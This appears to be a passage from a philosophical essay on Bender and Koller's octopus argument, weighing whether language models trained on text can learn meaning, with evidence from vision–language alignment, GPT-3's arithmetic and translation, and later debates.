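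Mandelkern and Linzen's argument weakens one detail of the octopus story. O's inability to pick out a coconut doesn't by itself stop his word "coconut" from referring to coconuts, just as people who can't pick out an elm can still talk about elms. The argument does less damage to Bender and Koller's thesis, which is about whether a system can *learn* the relation between words and the world. Mandelkern and Linzen note that they ask only whether the relation holds. O's message could be about coconuts even if O had no idea what it was about.

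A deflationary view remains possible, on which the model only borrows its reference from human speakers. A printed sentence about Peano refers to him because somebody wrote it, and nobody would say that the printing press refers to anyone. Harnad's complaint about meanings that are parasitic on those in people's heads would apply to a model's output too. Mandelkern and Linzen's position is compatible with this view, because they distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself does.

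But Luke is a borrower too, since other people fixed what "Peano" refers to. So the dispute is over what a borrower has to contribute. An obvious candidate is the intention to use the name as others use it. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) accepts externalism but holds that this intention is necessary. A speaker can intend to refer to something without knowing anything about its nature or how the word came to refer to it, so Luke's ignorance is no evidence that intentions are unnecessary. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that speakers may need an implicit intention of this sort and leave open whether models have one. They ask only that models not be held to a higher standard than children, who refer to things without any clear idea of a speech community.

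Their last example is Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with an interactive text screen as his only contact with the world. He learns to send messages like "Get me out of here!" and Luke's sentence about Peano. Most people would presumably say that he refers to Peano, which makes it hard to believe that reference needs sight or touch. But Izzy can try out messages and see what people do in response, so he isn't learning from form alone, and Bender and Koller's argument doesn't cover learning from interaction.

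### Colour words and unlabelled photographs

Perhaps a learner of form needs only a little contact with objects. In *To Dissect an Octopus*, Julian Michael imagines that O has worked out from text where every colour word lies on scales from light to dark, warm to cool, and saturated to washed out, but doesn't know what any of those scale words mean. O then follows the cable ashore and asks A to show him what "light", "warm", "saturated" and their opposites look like. After this short lesson he can apply every colour word he knows, including "lavender", which nobody has shown him.

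Michael asks where O learned the meaning of "lavender", and the only answer he can accept is partly underwater and partly on land. Bender came close to agreeing in the conference chat. She wrote that a learner who gets "a toe hold somewhere" could in principle combine it with the structure of language "to get a long ways". If so, text might supply nearly everything except the toehold, which makes the milder wording of the thesis much easier to defend than the stronger one.

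Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on English text and on a very large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. It can train on the photographs in any way that uses only images. They think that, given a picture, the model could not answer a question such as "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?"

Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023), in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, tested the assumption that what a model learns from text has no usable relation to what another learns from images. They used fourteen language models, from the BERT, GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA-2 families, and fourteen vision models. Each model represents a concept as a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as a point in space. For each concept, they averaged a language model's vectors for the word over many Wikipedia sentences and a vision model's vectors over many pictures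 of the thing.

They then used a list of matching pairs, such as the image vector and the word vector for "apple", to line up the two spaces. With A for the image vectors and B for the word vectors, they looked for the matrix R that minimises

‖RA − B‖, subject to RᵀR = I.

The condition means R can rotate or reflect the cloud of image points but can't stretch or bend it, so all distances between the points stay the same. If a rotation that fits apples and bananas also maps the picture of a lemon to the word "lemon", the two models must have arranged their concepts in a similar way.

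The researchers fitted the rotation on thousands of training pairs and tested it on concepts that weren't among them, with 79,059 words and phrases as candidates. For the best pair of models, a correct word was among the 100 nearest candidates 64.1% of the time, compared with 0.15% by chance and 0.61% for a baseline using only word length and frequency. Larger language models matched the vision models better. Even with only 297 training pairs, the results were clearly better than chance.

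A hit within 100 words is fairly rough, however. One picture of a carabiner, a climber's metal clip, landed among words like "clamp", "wrench" and "screwdriver", with "carabiner" a little further away. The nearest word was exactly right only about one time in twenty. The highest-scoring vision models had been trained on pictures that people had sorted into categories, which may have helped. Models trained on images without such labels scored lower, but still far above chance.

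Li and colleagues argue that Bender and Koller's case fails if the two spaces can be aligned with few or no pairs. Their results fit Michael's picture well, because a few hundred examples revealed a good deal about thousands of other concepts. But the photograph test allows no pairs, and the existing methods that Li and colleagues tried without pairs all failed. These methods did find the right answer when they started from a slightly disturbed version of it, so the researchers suspect that they would succeed with enough random starting points.

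Newer work has come closer. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, review many such comparisons, including one by Schnaus and colleagues that used no matched pairs of words and pictures. Ten words can be assigned to ten groups of pictures in 3,628,800 ways, and Schnaus and colleagues looked for the assignment under which the distances among the words best agree with the distances among the groups. On one set of ten categories, up to 100% of the matches were correct. A version designed for wider use correctly classified 51.1% of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten categories, where guessing would get 10%.

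Separate text and images can therefore share enough structure to connect some words with pictures, which Bender and Koller's test seems to rule out. But ten categories are a very small vocabulary, and somebody had already chosen words that fitted the pictures. Working out how many dogs are jumping also takes more than matching "dog" to dogs.

### When does a matching structure represent the world?

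Anders Søgaard, one of Li's co-authors, explains the match by arguing that words people use together tend to refer to things that occur together. Someone describing a hike will probably mention mountains, trails and camping, so these words end up close together in a language model, as the things do in people's experience. Ramidi and Scharp quote and adopt this explanation. They think it could explain how a model's words get their meaning, provided that patterns in the world caused the patterns in the text in the right way. They also suggest a solution for the octopus, who could use a camera and search for a mapping between his pictures and the islanders' words.

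Ramidi and Scharp reject a more ambitious reading, Minyoung Huh and colleagues' "Platonic" hypothesis, which they take to mean that models are converging on the fundamental structure of reality. "Dragon" sits near "serpent" and "monster" in English, and the same holds for the Portuguese equivalents, although there are no dragons. The example is awkward for Ramidi and Scharp's own view too. If "dragon" fits the shared structure as neatly as "dog" does, then fitting it can't be all that makes "dog" refer to dogs. The causal history has to explain much of the reference, as it did for Mandelkern and Linzen.

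The philosopher Iwan Williams raises a related objection in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025). Structural matches are easy to find, even between unrelated things. The distances between states of a frog's brain might mirror the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog would not be representing asteroids. According to Williams, a structure represents something only if the system exploits the match, so that the match helps explain why the system succeeds at its task.

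The argument from alignment faces a real difficulty. In a study that Williams discusses, Abdou and colleagues found that colour words in a language model's space are arranged somewhat like the colours themselves. But the model may only encode which words occur near "turquoise" and "navy". If those word patterns happen to mirror the colours, the model's internal states will too, even if the resemblance plays no role of its own in what the model does.

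Williams thinks experiments could distinguish between these possibilities. Researchers would need cases where the word patterns don't match the facts. Countries whose largest city is not the capital probably provide such cases, since "Australia" may well appear more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". Researchers could then shift a model's internal states towards the pattern of the facts or towards the pattern of the words, and see which change improves its performance more.

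Chen and colleagues did part of this in 2023. They shifted two models' internal states for a city away from those that matched its real coordinates, and the models got much worse at naming the city's country. Williams sees two gaps in this evidence. Chen and colleagues didn't run the same test on a rival structure based on word patterns, and they scored the answers for truth although the models had been trained only to predict text. Williams argues that success for such a model means giving the most probable continuation, whether or not it is true. Further training on people's ratings of its answers changes what counts as success, because raters reward answers partly for being true. That training does more to favor keeping track of the world itself, but the resulting model is no longer a language model in Bender and Koller's sense.

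## What does the success of later language models show?

In the appendices to their paper, Bender and Koller tested their argument on GPT-2. They gave it a plea for help against the bear and printed five continuations, none of which offered useful advice to someone with a couple of sticks. They also had it complete "Three plus five equals" five times, and it never gave the right answer. They attributed the useless advice to GPT-2 not knowing the meaning of the sentences it generates. Simple arithmetic, they wrote, was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM" (language model).

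### Bears and sums on GPT-3

OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, a month before Bender and Koller presented their paper. According to Quanta Magazine, it was more than 100 times as large as GPT-2, but it was trained the same way, by predicting text. The blogger Gwern Branwen gave GPT-3 several of Bender and Koller's prompts. *To Dissect an Octopus* reports that it got the arithmetic right and, with some effort on the prompter's part, produced reasonable-sounding advice about the bear.

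OpenAI had tested addition more systematically, with sets of 2,000 questions such as "What is 48 plus 76?" The scores depended on how many digits the numbers had and on whether the prompt included solved examples.

| Digits in each number (at most) | No solved example (% correct) | One example | Several examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| 3 | 34.2 | 65.5 | 80.4 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
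| 5 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 9.3 |

So Bender and Koller's prediction about arithmetic was wrong, at least for short sums. They could answer that a system can add correctly without knowing what numbers are, as a cash register does. But then GPT-2's wrong sums were not evidence that it hadn't learned meaning. Julian Michael likewise argues in his essay that anyone unconvinced by a model's successes should be equally sceptical about the failures in the appendices.

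GPT-2 and GPT-3 both learned only from text, so the lack of some other kind of input can't explain why GPT-2 failed at three plus five. A bigger network and more text were enough for GPT-3 to succeed. The computer scientist Yejin Choi saw a similar jump in common-sense knowledge. She told Quanta Magazine that GPT-2 was "near zero" and GPT-3 about two-thirds good.

*To Dissect an Octopus* explains another weakness of the GPT-2 trials. In the story, O practises predicting B's replies and then has to supply them, whereas GPT-2 learned to continue web pages. A web page that opens with a cry about a bear may be a joke or a short story, and the next line of a story needn't be good advice. A model can predict text well and still produce falsehoods, because people seldom write down obvious truths, and "pigs fly" may well be a more common phrase than "pigs walk". Michael gives an example from Allyson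 Ettinger's tests of BERT, in which the model's top guesses for the gap in "A robin is not a _____" were "robin" and "bird". Those guesses could reflect what people tend to write rather than a failure to understand "not". Michael adds that even an atom-for-atom copy of a human would fail a test of truthfulness if its output were predicted web text.

### Stored advice and new situations

Michael was not impressed by Branwen's bear result either. Branwen had revised the prompt until GPT-3 produced something like official advice on handling wildlife, which was almost certainly in its training data. In the thought experiment, B would have to deal with something new, anticipate what A needs and think of a solution. Michael also thought that a partner who needs so much coaxing is hardly helpful. This objection is much weaker now that assistants answer plain requests. The objection about training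 data is more serious, because it applies to any question that someone has already answered in writing.

Bender and Koller anticipated the objection that enough text would cover nearly every situation, and that O could handle a new one by treating it as a blend of old ones. They replied that speakers never stop forming new intents, and O can't store an answer to each. They added that even a system with high benchmark scores would not be doing "human-analogous NLU". Recall does help to some extent. *To Dissect an Octopus* mentions a model by Khandelwal and colleagues that got better at predicting words by looking up stored text.

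But GPT-3 didn't do its sums by looking them up. OpenAI searched the training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions in its test and found only 17, yet the model got about 1,600 right. When it made mistakes, it had often failed to carry a 1, which suggests that it was calculating rather than recalling answers. The procedure it had learned was poor and failed on longer numbers. Still, it worked on sums that weren't in the training text, which the memorisation reply can't explain.

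By late 2026 the contrast is far greater. In May, The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In December, GeekRadar reported that another internal OpenAI result disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. A model could not have retrieved either proof, because nobody had written it before.

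Mathematics differs from the castaways' conversation in that a reader can check a proof from the text alone, whereas the castaways talk about a changing world. This difference supports the memorisation reply less than it seems to, because B can't see A's island either. When A forms a new intent, she has to put the news into words, and O gets the same words as B. B also has a lifetime of experience with objects and people, but the endless supply of new intents doesn't settle whether text can make up for that experience, which is the original dispute.

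### The octopus and the bear experts

In *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* (2024), the philosopher Reto Gubelmann changes the story so that O can pass the story's hardest test. O also taps the conversations of two more islanders, C and D, who have become world-class at fending off bears with sticks and talk about nothing else. After listening for long enough, O can give A proficient advice. Like Sahlgren and Carlsson's octopus on the internet cable, O has received more text but still has had no contact with bears.

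Gubelmann concludes that two different problems are called grounding. One is an engineering problem, where a machine can't do something because it lacks a link to the world. The problem would remain however anyone described it. The other is philosophical, and would disappear if theorists stopped thinking about meaning in a certain way. Since O can now help A, Gubelmann thinks anyone who still sees a problem must be worried about the philosophical one.

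This works as a reply to the bear scene, but it simply assumes that O would learn enough, much as Bender and Koller assumed that he wouldn't. Michael's objection also applies, because O might be repeating what C once told D. A better version would give A a problem that C and D had never discussed, so that its author could no longer simply assume the answer.

Gubelmann's more ambitious argument is about what meaning is. Bender and Koller explain it as a relation between expressions and something else. Gubelmann prefers a pragmatist view, drawn from Ludwig Wittgenstein and Robert Brandom, that words mean what they do because a community has norms for using them correctly. English speakers can use "this is a dog" to claim that the thing they are pointing at is a dog, but they can't use "tkr br drkg" for anything, because they have no norms for using it. People who follow such norms leave patterns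 in what they write, and a model can infer the norms from those patterns. On Gubelmann's view, a model that does this has learned what the words mean.

According to Gubelmann, the two views lead to opposite predictions. If meaning is a mapping onto the world, a text-trained model should be unable to do some language tasks, whereas if meaning is norm-governed use, there is no such limit in principle. He thinks the performance of language models since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 clearly favours the second view, and cites OpenAI's report that GPT-4 reached the 90th percentile on the US bar exam and the 99th on a test of verbal reasoning for graduate applicants.

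Someone can hold that meaning depends on a connection between words and the world without predicting that a system trained only on text will use language badly. Searle thought that words connect to the world, yet he allowed that the room in his thought experiment could produce perfect Chinese. Bender and Koller did predict failure, so later models' exam results count against that prediction, but their theory of meaning could still be correct.

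Gubelmann's example also causes him difficulty. The norm for "this is a dog" concerns an animal that the speaker is pointing at. A model could learn many norms from text, such as which remarks commit a speaker to which others and what counts as a fitting reply. It could even learn descriptions of when people say "this is a dog". But following that norm means using the sentence for dogs and not for cats, which requires some way of telling the animals apart. The pragmatist view therefore still needs a link between language and objects, though it treats that link as one part of using a language, while Bender and Koller treat it as the basis of all meaning.

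Gubelmann also argues that there is no reason to suppose language models contain inner symbols that need grounding. Harnad raised the symbol grounding problem against the theory that people think by manipulating inner symbols. Jerry Fodor, who called this inner code the language of thought, argued for it partly on the grounds that people can form endlessly many new thoughts and that their thoughts are systematically connected, so that they can see, for example, what follows from what. Gubelmann sees no solid evidence that language models have either ability.

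This is in tension with Gubelmann's argument from success. In the same paper, he takes good performance as evidence that models face no limit in principle, and weak systematic reasoning as evidence that they have no inner symbols. Models that prove difficult theorems are much better at working out what follows from what than the models of 2024. By his own standard, this is more reason to posit inner symbols, which could bring back the grounding problem. He writes that he would have to reconsider the argument if research produced decisive reasons for positing such symbols.

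### What can a passed test establish?

At a symposium in 2015, someone asked Leora Morgenstern, who helped propose the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC), what it would mean if a statistical learning system passed it. The challenge asks what a pronoun refers to in sentences where the answer is supposed to require common sense. Morgenstern answered, "then the WSC is not the test we thought it was". Michael's *To Dissect an Octopus* recounts the exchange and says she was proved right. Researchers later found accidental clues in the questions, and systems scored over 90% while still failing other tests of understanding. But Michael warns that someone who gives Morgenstern's answer every time a system passes a test has decided in advance that no evidence of understanding will count.

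The clues matter because they offer another explanation of the score. This suggests judging later successes by asking what else could have produced them. Success on a single multiple-choice test often has another possible explanation. But when a system adds unfamiliar numbers, translates, writes programs and proves theorems, explaining each success by a separate trick becomes unwieldy. Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, then favours some general ability behind all of them.

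Occam's razor doesn't show that the ability behind these successes is a grasp of meaning in Bender and Koller's sense. They could accept every success and attribute it to a rich and general command of form. The razor is more useful when applied to the learner's task. A learner that has to account for millions of sentences about bears will do better with a compact description of one kind of large, strong animal than with a list of phrases. This gives some reason to expect a model trained on text to pick up the structure of what the text is about. But equally compact descriptions can differ in how they map onto the world. In Jin and Rinard's experiment with the Karel robot, an interpretation of the network's states that swapped left and right fitted almost as well as the correct one.

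Good answers can also be consistent with several accounts of what a model knows. The developers of T5, another of Google's models, found that after further training it could answer factual questions about things that this training hadn't covered. One could say that T5 stores facts or equally, as *To Dissect an Octopus* points out, that it stores what encyclopedias tend to report, what people commonly believe, or what American schools teach. These mostly agree with the facts, so a useful test would need questions on which they disagree. Similarly, O might predict B's replies perfectly from patterns that stop holding once bear attacks become common.

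The length and openness of a test also matter. When OpenAI asked people to tell GPT-3's news articles from human ones, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Michael considers this a fair but very weak test, because nobody could question the writer or raise anything new. Bender commented to him that a human's capabilities surely "extend far beyond generating journalistic prose". Since then, hundreds of millions of people have held long, open-ended conversations with assistants. These come much closer to the unrestricted communication that Koller said would expose a form-only learner, although the assistants are not form-only learners.

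### Training on more than text

Developers now train assistants on images, on people's ratings of answers and on the results of running code. Bender and Koller exempted all three from their argument in 2020. The exam results that Gubelmann cites are therefore weak evidence about learning from text alone, and the same is probably true of the proofs of 2026. Some philosophers think the extra training can supply the grounding that text alone cannot. As Gubelmann describes it, *The Vector Grounding Problem* accepts that language models have a grounding problem but argues that training on human feedback can solve it, because the feedback ties a model's outputs causally to the world.

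Bender and Koller can accept all this and keep their claim about learning. But if that claim doesn't apply to the assistants people use, the octopus argument gives no reason to think that those assistants understand nothing. Anyone who thinks so needs another argument, for instance that ratings and program outputs contain too little information about what speakers intend.

A fairer test uses a base model, which hasn't yet had the additional training. GPT-3 was a base model in 2020, so its simple sums are better evidence than a difficult proof from a later system. Even a base model doesn't learn from form in the purest sense, however. Web text contains solved exercises, unit tests and summaries introduced by "tl;dr", and Bender and Koller were unsure whether such cues already carry a signal beyond form. Solved examples in a prompt raise the same doubt, but this makes only a limited difference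 here because GPT-3 got 76.9% of the two-digit sums right with no examples in the prompt.

Base models can also fail to show what they have learned, because they continue text and don't try to help. GPT-2's replies about the bear may be an example. Training a model on ratings makes it easier to question, but anyone who then finds knowledge in it has to show that the knowledge didn't come from the ratings.

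### Translation without paired texts

Bender and Koller said that accurate translation learned without paired texts would seem to contradict them. GPT-3 came close to this when translating into English. OpenAI hadn't built it to translate, and about 93% of the words in its training text were English. Given some sample translations in the prompt, it scored 39.5 from Romanian into English on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100. The best system OpenAI could find that had learned from paired texts scored 39.9. GPT-3 did much worse translating out of English, scoring 21.0 into Romanian, compared with 38.5 for the best system trained on paired texts.

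GPT-3's ability to translate isn't a clean example of the case that Bender and Koller described. OpenAI barely filtered the web text by language, so the training data mixed languages within documents and even within sentences. Such text is bound to include incidental translations, for example in language lessons, bilingual notices and foreign quotations accompanied by an English version. The sample translations in the prompt were paired texts too. To produce the counterexample, researchers would have to remove all translations from the training text and the prompt, then test how much of the ability remained.

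If they did and the model still translated well, it would have matched "chien" with "dog" because the two words have similar relations to other words in their languages, presumably because French and English speakers live among the same animals. That would be strong evidence that text carries information about the world it describes. It wouldn't show that the model connects either word with dogs, so Bender and Koller could still say that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. But anyone who makes that argument should also stop citing bad translations as evidence that a system doesn't understand.

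### The reception, and Bender's later statements

Quanta Magazine interviewed 19 current and former language-processing researchers in 2025 about these years, and their memories of the octopus paper differ a good deal. Sam Bowman, now at Anthropic, took its message to be that "there's nothing to see here" and called the paper quite divisive. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University said the field's reckoning really happened during the "understanding wars". Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, recalled giving GPT-3 logic questions to show his group that it had merely memorised things, but he ended up admitting that it was "much more than a party trick".

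The dispute soon widened. Timnit Gebru, then an AI ethics researcher at Google, asked Bender whether she knew of any papers on the possible downsides of ever larger language models, which led to their joint paper on "stochastic parrots". Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India thought that some of Bender's points deserved attention but disliked how the whole community took sides over the paper. In 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, researchers in the field were surveyed on 30 controversial positions. Liam Dugan, a doctoral student, saw in the survey a linguistic side that distrusted the models, a group in the middle, and a side he thought "completely crazy" for believing that scale would lead to general intelligence.

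Bender still defends the octopus argument. Her slides from 2025 present it and state its main premise in terms of GPT-3 and similar models, whose only input, she writes, is form. She also said in 2025, of the hope that the paper would end the arguments on Twitter, "It did not put an end to it." In *ACL Is Not an AI Conference* (2024), Bender, as president of the ACL, told its members that machine learning provides many useful techniques for language technology, and that her concerns begin when the focus shifts to "AI".

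That claim was true of GPT-3 in 2020, and no test score could make it false, because it describes what the model was trained on. It is also consistent with what Bender wrote in the conference chat about the purpose of the story. The prediction about arithmetic, however, was about a model's output, and GPT-3 had already falsified it before the conference began.
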